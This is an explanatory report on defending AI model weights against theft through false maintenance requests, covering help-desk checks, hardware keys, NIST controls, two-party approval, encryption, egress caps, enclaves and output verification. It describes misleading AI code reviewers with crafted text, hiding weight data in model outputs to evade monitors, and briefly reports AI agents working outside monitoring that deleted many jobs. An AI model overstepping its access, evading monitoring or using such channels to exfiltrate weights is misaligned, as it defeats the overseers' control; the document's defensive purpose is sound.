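*Defending Against UNC3944* (2025) is a guide by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to a group that overlaps with Scattered Spider. Mandiant advises help desks not to rely on dates of birth or the last digits of a Social Security number, which the group often has. For privileged accounts at least, it recommends checks such as seeing the person on camera or face to face, inspecting an identity document and asking challenge questions. The questions are probably the weakest of these checks, since Scattered Spider reads its victims' internal messages.

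A call-back is simpler. The person who receives the request hangs up and rings the employee on the number in the company's own records. A caller can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but that doesn't let them answer the employee's phone. Mandiant later advised help desks never to reset a password without calling back. The American Hospital Association treats a call-back as the minimum for password resets and new devices, and suggests also contacting the employee's supervisor. It reports that one large health system that fell victim to such a scheme now makes staff come to the help desk in person.

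A call-back fails if an attacker has persuaded someone to change the employee's number on record, or has taken over the number itself, because the call then goes to the attacker. A company can require a stronger check for anyone whose details changed recently, but recognising the person's voice should not count as that check. In its digital identity guidelines of July 2025, NIST forbids systems from verifying people by comparing voices, and a help-desk worker who trusts a familiar voice is relying on the same kind of evidence.

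Requests from suppliers' staff need a separate check. Mandiant has seen attackers pose as suppliers' support staff, and warns that the usual checks may not apply to such staff. A cloud provider's technician, for example, may not appear in the developer's staff records. The developer can call the contact named in its contract with the provider and ask whether the provider opened the job.

Even a successful call-back proves only that the employee made the request. If someone else tricked the employee into making it, the employee will truthfully confirm it. The recipient therefore also has to check whether the work is genuine, by asking the person responsible for the migration or looking at records that the requester can't edit.

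### Why hardware keys resist phishing

The company also has to be sure that the right person logs in to approve or carry out the work. A hardware security key does this with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays inside the device, and the company's login server holds the matching public key. At each login, the server sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key.

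Fake login pages don't work against this method because FIDO2, the main standard for such devices, ties each private key to a website's address. On a fake site, the device looks for a key that belongs to the fake address, so nothing it produces will work on the real site. This protects employees even if they don't notice anything wrong, as NIST requires when it defines phishing resistance as protection that does not rely on the user's vigilance.

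One-time codes fail that test because nothing ties a code to a particular website, so a fake page can relay it to the real one while it is still valid. The codes do have replay resistance, which means that a thief who records a used code can't use it again later, because each code works only once.

Approving a login by tapping a notification also depends on the user's judgement. Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing body, reports in its alert *Cyber Incidents TLP WHITE* (2026) that the attackers who targeted ReliaQuest in August used a stolen password and an approved notification to open an employee's dashboard. According to the alert, a separate check on the device then stopped them from going further, though the attackers claim otherwise.

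Not all suppliers use "phishing-resistant" in NIST's sense. Mandiant applies it to apps that ask the user to match a number, whereas NIST excludes methods that depend on copying a code by hand. Mandiant recommends FIDO2 keys for privileged roles. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed known attacks on FIDO2 and tested new ones in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*. They concluded that the claim that FIDO2 resists phishing "largely holds true".

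### Replacing a lost key

Help-desk resets, which Scattered Spider has exploited, can undo this protection. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported several more recent cases in a 2026 alert.

Disabling a key is much less risky than replacing one. NIST tells organisations to treat a lost key as stolen and disable it promptly, because leaving a stolen key active usually does more harm than disabling a good one by mistake. A help desk can therefore disable a key after a brief check, but it should check far more carefully before issuing a replacement, even if the employee loses a day's work while waiting.

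An engineer with a spare key can avoid most of these conversations. NIST encourages users to keep at least two separate login methods, so that someone who loses one key can log in with the other and register a new one. Whenever someone adds a method or recovers an account, the system must notify the account holder separately and explain how to dispute the change. For accounts at NIST's highest levels of both login security and identity checking, recovery requires a match with a biometric record, such as a fingerprint, from an earlier on-site meeting.

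*On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack possibilities* (Sakimura, 2025) points out a gap in these rules. To add a login method, a user must log in at the highest level the account already supports or at the level of the new method, whichever is lower. If an account has only a password, someone who steals it can therefore register their own hardware key. Sakimura acknowledges that the separate notification partly addresses this.

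The gap does not affect accounts that already have an equally strong key, so it matters most for new staff and during a company-wide move to keys. The BlackFile group used such a move as its pretext. Sakimura proposes that the organisation require a login as strong as the new key, repeat the identity check, or trust the new key only as much as the old login.

Weaker alternatives to the key create a similar problem. According to *Is FIDO2 Passwordless Authentication a Hype or for Real?* (2022), among the 100 most popular websites, every one that supported FIDO2 in 2021 also let users choose another method. In a user study the paper cites, 55% of participants fell for a live phishing attack, and another 35% might have fallen for an attempt to switch them from the key to a weaker method. These figures are old and concern public websites, which cannot easily turn away customers who have no key.

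An employer can require staff to log in with keys. Mandiant recommends blocking older login methods for administrators and letting staff register new methods only from trusted locations and approved devices. It also suggests an alert when the same device or phone number appears on several people's accounts, since an attacker may have registered it.

### The NIST controls for maintenance

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies and many companies use, and one family of those controls covers maintenance. FedRAMP, the US programme that sets security requirements for federal agencies' cloud providers, reproduces that family's seven main controls and 21 stricter additions, called enhancements, in *Maintenance (MA)*.

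| Control | What it requires | Effect on a false request |
|---|---|---|
| MA-1: Policy | A written policy, procedures and an official in charge | Gives staff a rule to cite when a caller presses them |
| MA-2: Controlled maintenance | Schedule, approve, monitor and record all work, then check that security controls still function | Exposes work that nobody planned and protections that somebody left switched off |
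| MA-3: Tools | Approve, control and monitor maintenance tools | Blocks a "repair" program that the company has not approved |
| MA-4: Remote maintenance | Approve and monitor remote sessions, require a strong login, and disconnect at the end | Stops a caller who wants remote control without approval, and closes the connection afterwards |
| MA-5: Personnel | List authorised people and firms, and supervise anyone else | Exposes an unlisted technician or puts a competent observer beside them |
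| MA-6: Timely maintenance | Obtain support or spare parts within a set time after a failure | Reduces the pressure to accept help from whoever offers it |
| MA-7: Field maintenance | Restrict or prohibit repairs outside trusted facilities | Gives staff grounds to refuse an improvised repair |

To match a request to planned work, staff need a reliable record of that work. An enhancement to MA-2 calls for complete, up-to-date records of all maintenance requested, scheduled, started or finished. A storage administrator who gets a call about a migration tonight can look for it in these records. If there is no entry, the administrator should contact the person responsible before doing anything.

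MA-5 is useful once the work begins, because it requires the supervisor to have the necessary access rights and technical competence. A receptionist might watch a technician without understanding what the technician is copying. Under a stricter enhancement, the company clears the machine's memory and removes or disconnects its storage before an unauthorised technician starts. On a server that holds weights, this would put the weights out of the technician's reach. At its middle level, Class C, FedRAMP requires the supervisor but not this enhancement.

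An enhancement to MA-3 covers maintenance equipment that leaves the building. The company must confirm that the equipment holds none of the company's data, wipe or destroy the equipment, keep it on site, or get an explicit exemption from a designated person. Silent Ransom Group's visitors, who left with copied files on portable drives, would have had trouble getting past a guard who enforced this rule.

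For remote maintenance, one enhancement requires that each session be approved and that named people be told its date and time in advance. If the storage team is among those notified, it could object to a session it wasn't expecting. None of FedRAMP's three baselines includes this enhancement, so a developer that wants it from a cloud provider may have to ask for it in the contract.

MA-4's requirement for "strong authentication" does not rule out logins that can be phished. Under NIST's explanatory note, as STIGViewer reproduces it, the login must use more than one factor and resist replay. A password combined with a one-time code can meet both conditions, yet a fake login page can capture both the password and the code. For access to weights, the company should require phishing-resistant keys.

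MA-4 also requires staff to end the session and its network connection when remote work is finished. Ending them does not necessarily remove an account or permission created for the job. The person who closes the ticket should check that these are gone too, because a forgotten account would let an attacker in later without any maintenance request.

MA-2 deals with the maintenance, repair and replacement of system components, so a company might class the copying of weights to new storage as ordinary operations and not apply the family's controls to it. The company's maintenance policy should state that it covers copying weights, whatever reason the requester gives.

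*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the draft standard for RAND's highest security level, adds nothing to NIST's Maintenance family of controls. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit industry group. The draft gives its own guidance on controls from ten other NIST families. But it is only a partial overlay, a set of additions to NIST's catalogue. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves the base controls in place.

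The draft covers visiting technicians under physical security. In the hardened areas that house the protected network, someone with the highest of the draft's five staff clearances must continuously escort a vendor, and the company must log everything the vendor does. At least two authorised people must be present in these areas at all times.

### Two-party control

Under two-party control, the system refuses a sensitive action until a second authorised person approves it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes the company's version. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, provide a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

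The security key protects against a stolen password, and the justification gives the second approver something to check. Because approval must come at the time of the request, nobody can reuse an approval given for earlier work. Access expires automatically, even if nobody remembers to revoke it. Anthropic says the system makes it less likely that compromising any one account would expose the weights.

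Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats these protections are meant to stop. That category includes anyone with lasting access to systems that process weights and anyone who can request temporary access. These are the people who use two-party control, which should still make theft harder for one of them acting alone, but Anthropic did not promise that its measures would be enough. The protections do cover criminal groups, so they are meant to stop theft by criminals who deceive an honest administrator.

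Thiergart and colleagues use NIST's term, dual authorisation, for the same idea. They consider it particularly important because a private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Their draft applies it above all to operations on the protected models and on the cryptographic keys that guard them. At least one of the two people must be a "custodian" with the highest clearance. Vetting for that clearance includes interviews with the candidate and referees, and the company repeats the screening every 13 months.

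The draft allows two ways to enforce the rule. Approval software can withhold access until both people agree, or the company can split a cryptographic secret so that neither person holds enough of it to act alone. A split secret is harder to bypass, because an administrator who controls the approval software may be able to change its rules.

A company that relies on software therefore needs two people to approve changes to the rules as well. Mandiant recommends requiring several administrators to approve changes to one widely used device-management system. Replacing an approver's security key should also require two people's approval. If a single help-desk worker can replace either approver's key, the arrangement depends on that worker.

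### When both approvers are wrong

Suppose each approver wrongly accepts a false request with probability p. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability p². In practice their errors are likely to be correlated. Let ρ stand for the correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two people always make the same decision. The chance that both accept is then

p² + ρp(1 − p).

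The second term is the covariance of the two decisions, a measure of how much they vary together. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and multiplying this by ρ gives the covariance. The table uses p = 10% only as an illustration, though it is close to the click rate for simulated phishing.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both accept | Chance that the second accepts if the first has |
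|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A second approver cuts the chance of approving a false request by a factor of ten if the two approvers' errors are independent, but by a factor of less than two if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

A correlation of 0.5 can be thought of as the two people making one joint decision on half of the requests and judging the other half separately. The chance that both accept is then half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. Adding a third approver who behaved in the same way would lower this only to 5.05%, while halving the correlation between the original two would lower it to 3.25%. Making their checks more independent would therefore help much more than adding another person.

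The difference grows if the attacker can keep trying. Over 20 separate attempts, a 1% chance each time gives the attacker an 18% chance of at least one success, and a 5.5% chance gives 68%. This assumes that nobody reacts to the failures. If the system reports every refusal to the security team, the attacker may get only one or two attempts.

A second approver who hardly looks at requests adds little protection, even if the two approvers' errors are independent. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers failed to reject about 86% of the dangerous commands. If the first approver missed 10% of false requests and the second missed 86%, adding the second would only reduce the share that got through from 10% to about 8.6%.

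Two approvers often make the same mistake because they read the same ticket. If the ticket gives a false reason for copying the weights, both may find the reason plausible without checking it. The second approver should check the request against a different source, for example by asking the team at the destination whether it expects the data.

People on the same team also tend to share assumptions. They may all know that a migration is due this month and accept a false request because it appears to be part of that work. They probably use the same chat channels, so an intruder who reads one can tailor a false request to all of them. An approver from another team is less likely to make the same mistake, but needs to know enough about storage to recognise an unusual transfer.

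Requiring two approvers does not guarantee two independent decisions, because one may defer to the other. An approver who sees that a senior engineer has already agreed may assume that the engineer checked the details. The engineer may have been less careful because they expected a second check. The approval software can reduce this problem by hiding each decision until both people have recorded theirs. Managers also have to accept that a junior employee will sometimes delay their work.

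Urgency affects both approvers at once, especially during an outage they are both trying to fix. A fixed waiting period before any unscheduled copy of the weights would give them time to check the request by phone. It would also give the employee whose account sent the request a chance to notice and object.

NIST suggests rotating the duty between people to make collusion harder. Rotation also makes it harder for an attacker to predict whom to deceive, though a newcomer may know less about the planned work. For encryption equipment, Thiergart and colleagues require two devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one supplier's device does not defeat both. Human approvers similarly need different sources of information, so that one false document does not deceive them both.

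A company can estimate p and ρ by sending its approvers many harmless false requests. At p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, 100 tests would produce only five or six joint failures on average, too few for a precise estimate. But even a few tests would show whether the second approver ever contacts anyone outside the ticket.

### Emergency access

An attacker can exploit emergency ("break-glass") access by falsely reporting an outage, which explains both the haste and the missing approval.

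The case for letting one person copy the weights in an emergency is weak. In its discussion of dual authorisation, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when public and environmental safety require an immediate response. A stalled training run is expensive, but it rarely endangers anyone. Most urgent repairs also do not require copying the weights outside their usual systems. Staff need to restart servers, replace machines or reload a model from storage the company has already approved. Emergency permissions can cover that work and exclude exports.

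A second approver should be available even when someone really must export the weights. Anthropic requires approval at the time of the request, so somebody has to be on call at night. A rota costs money, but it removes the most common excuse for letting one person approve an export alone. The two people on call should preferably work in different places, so that the same incident does not affect them both.

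The login system may fail. Mandiant recommends that infrastructure have separate administrator accounts that do not depend on the company's main user directory. These accounts need a second login factor and long passwords stored outside the company's usual password vault. Mandiant intends them to keep out intruders who have taken over the directory, but they would also work when the directory is down. Because the accounts are outside the directory, the company needs to monitor them separately and send an alert whenever anyone uses one.

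Emergency access should expire automatically, and someone who took no part in the repair should review it soon afterwards. The reviewer can compare the log with the fault that staff reported and check whether the repair required everything they did. MA-2's check that security controls still work is especially important after an emergency repair, because people fixing an outage often switch protections off. Staff should also replace any password or key they used, since several people may otherwise still know it when the next emergency begins.

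Frequent use of emergency access is a warning sign. It may mean that the normal process is too slow, in which case staff will learn to approve emergencies without thinking. It may also mean that someone is causing the failures, which RAND warned an attacker might do. In either case, the company should deal with the cause before emergency access becomes routine.

### Standing exceptions

An exception can outlast the emergency or project that justified it. The company may have exempted a backup account from second approval, or allowed logins from one office without a second factor. Mandiant advises companies to review which network locations are exempt from the second factor. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the next steps for its own security, along with better tracking of whether staff resolve exceptions on time.

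Even rare exceptions to the two-approver rule matter, because an attacker can choose which route to use. If a false request has a 1% chance of success with two approvers and a 10% chance through an exempt route with one, an attacker who knows about the exemption will use it. The company's risk is then close to 10%, however many genuine requests get two approvals.

Some exemptions are unavoidable because it is impractical to have two people approve every nightly backup. The company can instead require two people to approve the definition of the job, including its source, destination and schedule. The backup account can then run the job every night without further approval, but any change to the definition needs a new approval. Every exemption should have an owner and an expiry date, after which it ends unless two people renew it.

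### AI-assisted review

AI models can do some of the checking. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially changes to less sensitive files and minor updates to already approved work. Code review matters for model weights because software controls who can copy them and where they can be sent. A one-line change to a list of approved destinations could matter more than a long change elsewhere. For code that contains weights or controls security, Anthropic also required additional reviews of some changes and made particular teams responsible for critical parts.

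In one Anthropic experiment, an AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers rejected only 13.6%. If their errors had been independent, the two together would have missed about 9.5% of the commands, hardly fewer than the 11% that the AI reviewer missed alone. People who investigate a request properly should do much better than those testers, who were answering prompts during other work.

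However, an attacker can write text to mislead an AI reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues warn of malicious code designed to compromise AI-based code review, and say that the best available methods for detecting such material are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. Their draft requires companies to hold all external data in a separate area until it passes screening, and to have people review at least a sample of what the screening software flags.

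An AI reviewer may also tend to err on the same requests as the agent it checks. If both use the same model and read the same ticket, text that misleads the agent may well mislead the reviewer too. Using a different model for the reviewer would help somewhat, though many attacks in the 2026 competition worked on several models. Giving the reviewer the migration schedule and the storage register instead of the ticket's free text would probably help more.

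An AI reviewer should be able to refuse a request for access to weights or refer it to the security team, but it should not replace either human approver. It can then add protection without being able to approve a theft. The remaining danger is that the human approvers check less carefully because they expect the AI to catch everything. The company can test for this by letting some of its harmless false requests past the AI reviewer and counting how many the human approvers still reject.

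## Protecting weights during backup and migration

Even two careful approvers will sometimes accept a false request, so a company also has to limit what they can release by mistake. If the storage team handles only encrypted files, and only the company's own hardware can obtain the keys, an administrator or AI agent who believes a false migration request cannot give a thief usable weights.

### Keeping fewer copies

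Every full copy of the weights gives an attacker another place to look and another team to deceive. A company can't protect a copy it has forgotten, which is why RAND warned about old checkpoints and temporary files. The company can assign each copy an owner and a deletion date, and record them in a register. Staff should delete the source copy once a migration has succeeded, and back up only the checkpoints they would restore.

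Commercial pressure favours keeping copies of the weights in more places. In February 2026 Anthropic listed its best model as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as its own service, which probably means full copies in data centres run by several companies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that report on rud.is, notes that Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. One reason is that new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies. Another is that tighter customer checks and defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

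### Encryption with separately held keys

Encryption makes a weight file unreadable to anyone without the right key. In a common arrangement, the company encrypts each copy with its own data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key that never leaves a separate key service. The company can move the encrypted data key with the file, because only the key service can decrypt it. A machine that needs to run the model requests the data key from the key service, which checks the request before releasing the key.

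If the weights file is encrypted and someone outside the storage team controls the keys, the team, or an agent working for it, can back up, move and restore the file without being able to read it. An attacker who persuades an administrator to send the file to an outside server gets terabytes of useless data unless they also deceive whoever controls the keys.

This protection disappears if the same account can copy the file and use the key. Many storage systems decrypt data automatically for any account with permission to read it. Such encryption protects the data if someone steals the disk, but an administrator who copies the file still gets a readable version. The backup account should therefore be able to copy the encrypted file but not use its key. Emergency "break-glass" access can also undo this separation if it gives one person rights to both the storage and the keys.

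Giving each copy its own data key also makes cleanup easier after a migration. When the company destroys the key to the old copy, any fragment left on a retired disk becomes useless. But destroying the wrong key makes a backup unrecoverable, so the company needs a protected spare of each key it still relies on, stored away from the weights.

### Hardware that proves its identity

The key service must check that a machine is allowed to receive a key. A server name in a ticket is poor evidence, because the requester may have supplied it. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues for RAND's highest security level requires AI accelerators (the processors that run large models) to prove their identity cryptographically. This is called attestation. It works much like a login with a hardware security key, except that the accelerator also signs a record of the firmware it started with. The key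 service compares that firmware with the approved version and checks that the chip is in the company's inventory. If both checks pass, it encrypts the data key so that only this accelerator can read it.

Without the inventory check, a thief could buy a genuine accelerator and pass verification. The signature also identifies the chip but not its location, so the company should suspend a chip's inventory entry whenever the chip leaves the building for repair.

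Under the draft, the weights arrive encrypted and become readable only inside the accelerator, which encrypts data again before it reaches the rest of the server. Even someone with full administrative rights over the server could not read the accelerator's protected memory. Like a deceived storage administrator, a deceived server administrator would therefore have nothing readable to send.

Current chips do not fully meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and that commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not rely on the main processor. New hardware features take years to develop, so the draft tells companies to approach chip makers while designs can still be changed. It also tells them to test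 a sample of accelerators on delivery, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware.

### The NIST controls for backups and transport

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) requires organisations, under control CP-9, to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of backups. An enhancement, CP-9(8), calls for encryption. According to ATO Pathways' *An OSCAL Control*, which reproduces NIST's explanation, this applies to backups at both the main and the alternate site, and the strength of the encryption should match the sensitivity of the information. A backup of the weights therefore needs encryption as strong as the original's.

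NIST's backup controls mainly address data loss, so they leave some gaps against theft. Open Security Architecture lists an enhancement that requires two people to approve deleting or destroying a backup but does not mention copying or restoring one. A thief can copy a backup without deleting it, so a developer should also require two people to approve any restoration outside the original system and any release of the backup's key.

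Another enhancement requires organisations to send backups to the alternate site fast enough to meet their recovery targets. This speed requirement conflicts with limits on outgoing data. To restore 2 terabytes within four hours, a company needs a link that carries about 139 megabytes per second. If that link can also reach an outside server, a thief can copy 2 terabytes in the same time. The link should therefore connect only the two approved sites.

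NIST also describes a second system in another location that can take over without losing information. For a model, that system holds a full copy of the weights and can obtain the keys, so it needs the same protections as the main system, including the approval rules.

For backups in transit, STIGViewer's copy of the catalogue points to MP-5, which covers the transport of physical media, and SC-8, which covers transmission over a network. MP-5 requires organisations to protect media outside controlled areas, keep track of them, document the journey and let only authorised people take part. For a drive of weights, the company can record its serial number, name the courier in advance and have the recipient confirm its arrival to a contact listed in the company's own records. The key should never travel with the drive, so that a courier deceived by a false change of address delivers only encrypted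 data.

NIST suggests digital signatures and cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) to protect a backup's integrity. After a migration, staff can use them to confirm that the new copy is complete before deleting the old one. NIST also warns that restating its controls does not amount to a procedure, so the company still has to specify who may restore a backup of the weights, where they may do so and who controls the key.

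### Egress limits

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. If S is the size of the weights and r the permitted rate, the time T needed to copy them is

T = S/r.

The table uses an illustrative model of 2 terabytes.

| Permitted rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Amount that can leave in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 86 gigabytes |
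| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 864 gigabytes |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 8.6 terabytes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 108 terabytes |

The cap has to make T longer than the company takes to notice a theft and stop it. M&S noticed its intruder after two days, and Odido learned of its loss two days after the attack. A developer that took two days would need a cap below about 11.6 megabytes per second just to catch the thief before all 2 terabytes had gone. Compressing the weights shortens T, so the cap should be set lower to leave a margin.

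The cap must also apply to the combined traffic of all outgoing connections. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 compromised servers. If each server had its own cap of 1 megabyte per second, all 2 terabytes could leave in 200 seconds.

### The exemption for migrations

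A company will not wait 23 days for a routine migration, so it has to allow some faster transfers. The 10-gigabit link in the table is 1,250 times as fast as the lowest cap. An attacker whose request qualifies for that link can copy the weights in 27 minutes, however strict the ordinary cap is. The decision to exempt a transfer therefore matters more than the exact value of the cap.

Limiting the exemption by time or volume offers little protection. An hour at 10 gigabits per second is enough to transfer 4.5 terabytes, or two copies of the example model. A volume limit has to allow at least one full copy, which is all a thief needs. The company has to restrict the destination instead. Ideally, the fast link physically connects only approved sites, so that nobody can redirect it to an outside address by changing a setting.

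Anthropic's February report describes several controls of this kind. The company's cloud systems prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. They also reject privileged operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits the use of a stolen session, but the migration link would be fast enough for someone to take the weights within that hour.

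When the company opens a new data centre, someone must be able to add it as a destination for the weights. An attacker can use a false request to get their own destination added, so this decision needs two-party control at least as much as the transfer does. The exemption for a new destination should be as narrow and short-lived as the credential for the copy.

An exemption from an egress limit could go unnoticed if it also switched off the count of outgoing data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a similar problem with a different safeguard. According to rud.is, contractors' conversations ran without bioweapon filters from May 2025 to April 2026, and the setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Exempt transfers should still be logged and should trigger an alert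 to the security team.

### Weight enclaves

A weight enclave is an isolated part of a network that holds the weights and the few systems that must read them. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, those systems include the ones used for training, answering requests and studying the model's internal workings. Each enclave lies inside a larger protected network with no connection to outside networks, so a thief would have to get the weights across two boundaries.

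Hardware enforces the limit on what can leave the enclave. An administrator who believes a false outage report may be able to raise a software limit in seconds, but raising a hardware limit requires changing the equipment. Thiergart and colleagues intend the limit to be low enough to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt. For the 2-terabyte model, a cap of about 63 kilobytes per second would make a thief wait a year. At roughly four bytes per token, that would still allow about 16,000 tokens per second, plenty for many research teams but far too little for a large public service.

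Only code that has passed testing and received a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave, so a deceived engineer could not install a supposed repair tool on the spot. Approving programs individually is not quite enough, because an attacker may be able to combine harmless operations to extract data. The draft therefore also calls for companies to verify the order in which operations run, or to allow only larger units of code that they have checked as a whole.

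Transfers above the limit must use encrypted physical media. The draft prohibits direct network connections between enclaves and confines each enclave to a single facility, so a migration between data centres requires moving drives. This gives guards and escorts a chance to intervene. But a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and once it has left the building, the bandwidth cap no longer protects the data on it. Security then depends on the encryption and on who can obtain the key.

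These rules create a problem for companies that train one model at several sites. The sites have to exchange updates to the weights, and a full update can be about as large as the model. At 1 megabyte per second, a single 2-terabyte exchange would take 23 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which sites exchange updates on physical media once a day. They acknowledge that training across sites may otherwise be infeasible.

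A secure network link between enclaves would solve this problem, but the draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series. It also sets no bandwidth thresholds and does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced preliminary egress controls in May 2025 and called them more experimental than its other new measures. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had seriously compromised its other systems would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected. The controls had already forced the company to learn how data left its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to suspicious activity.

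In February 2026 Anthropic said only that the limits made the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". The August report still listed them among ten controls, according to rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. It has good reason not to tell attackers the exact limits, but outsiders can't judge how much time the limits would give defenders or whether a migration can bypass them.

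Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. In its May 2026 safety roadmap, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, but without matching physical security, mostly to measure how much this reduced productivity. The company now plans to run some systems that answer requests in isolated environments "in the near future", which is more optimistic than it was in May.

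### Detecting a theft in progress

A cap on outgoing data gives the company time to notice a theft. Traffic accounting helps it do so by comparing the data that leaves a protected environment with a record of what should have left. For a migration, the amount sent should match the amount received at the approved destination, apart from a small overhead. If the source sent twice as much, someone may have made a second copy.

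Odido mistakenly believed that no data had left its systems, which an independent count of outgoing data might have corrected. A developer should keep such a count, like an agent's log, where storage administrators cannot alter it, because an attacker may have deceived one of them.

Copying is harder to notice than damage because a thief who copies a checkpoint leaves the original in place. In one incident in Anthropic's August report, AI agents were working outside the company's monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company found out only because an agent deleted a large number of jobs, as rud.is recounts. At the time of the report, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all use of its sensitive clusters.

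Decoy files can expose someone who is searching for weights. A company can create a false checkpoint that no genuine job needs and send an alert whenever anyone opens it. Anthropic says it uses honeypots (decoy systems and data) but does not say whether they include false weights. A decoy is less useful against an attacker who already knows the real checkpoint's name and asks for it. Scheduled backups also read the decoy, so the company must either exclude it from them or expect false alarms. An insider who can see the exclusion may recognise the decoy.

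NIST's control on preventing exfiltration calls for regular tests. A developer can try to send out a file of random data as large as its weights and see whether the cap blocks the transfer, how soon an alert appears and who responds. The developer should repeat the test during a real migration, when staff expect large transfers and may dismiss the alert.

### Checking that outputs came from the model

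A model's answers have to leave the protected environment, and someone who controls a serving machine could hide pieces of the weights in them. The method proposed by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues limits how much information can leave this way. It relies on a language model's answers being largely reproducible.

To choose each token, the software combines the model's probabilities with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the seed, the user's input and the answer, a separate machine with a trusted copy of the model can check whether the answer is plausible. It can check every position in a long answer at once, which takes considerably less computing time than generating the answer again token by token.

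Uncompromised machines do not always produce identical answers, because small rounding differences can change which token is chosen. The checking software therefore estimates how likely each token was, given the seed and some numerical noise, and flags the unlikely ones. If k tokens would be acceptable at one position, a thief can hide at most log₂ k bits there, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two.

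In the experiments, rounding left the choice of token open at only about 2% of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, a thief could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if the thief could choose freely among 100,000 tokens. The researchers call this estimate a simplification, since an attacker may find prompts that leave more choices open.

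The method was tested on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, a thief who wanted to avoid detection would have to use less than 0.5% of the answers' information capacity, making the theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a 1-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte of text a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

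The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Even a rate of 0.01% would produce 100,000 false alarms for every billion tokens checked. The security team would have to combine the results by user, request or machine, and the researchers leave that choice to each company.

A company could check a random sample of answers instead of every one. A terabyte a day is 500 million answers of 2 kilobytes each. If 1% of them contained hidden data, a random sample of 100,000 answers, or 0.02% of the total, would include about 1,000 of those. The sample must be unpredictable, because a thief who knew which answers the company would check could hide data in the others.

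Output verification's guarantee holds only if the checking machine and the logs have not been compromised and a thief has no other channel, such as the timing of messages. It also depends on every outgoing message being a response to a recorded input, which a backup is not. Output verification therefore does not stop a deceived administrator from copying the weight file directly, but it helps if a false repair request has led someone to install malicious software on a serving machine. The checking machine also needs its own full copy of the weights, which needs the same protection as the other copies.

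Anthropic, which employs one of the paper's authors, reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service came from a specific set of weights. It also began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which has revealed one rare and harmless fault. The company gave no error rates for the prototype, so the published bounds still come from models much smaller than frontier models.

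### The cost to research

Much of the burden of an enclave falls on researchers, because they often change their code many times a day, and each change to a program that reads the weights would need testing and a signature. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce this burden by keeping work that does not need the weights outside the enclave. They also suggest that a powerful model inside the enclave could plan experiments for less capable models outside to carry out.

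Anthropic has shown that a company can run a large service with some form of egress limit, despite the doubts of some of RAND's experts. It has not shown how low the limit can go, and its October update gives no figure for the loss of productivity that its prototypes were meant to measure.

Strict isolation also competes for staff with more basic security work. Anthropic postponed its prototypes from May to September 2026 so that the same people could first improve the security of its existing systems, which it judged would do more for safety. That order makes sense for a company whose backup account can still decrypt the weights, because separating the keys is much quicker than building an enclave.

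### When outputs grow

Egress limits work only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a company needs other controls if it stops being true. A cap must allow at least the legitimate daily output, so a thief who took over the whole allowance could copy the weights in the number of days given by their size divided by that output. For a 2-terabyte model, this is 20 days at 100 gigabytes a day, two days at 1 terabyte and one day at 2 terabytes. The time gets shorter as more customers raise the daily output, or if the model is made more compact.

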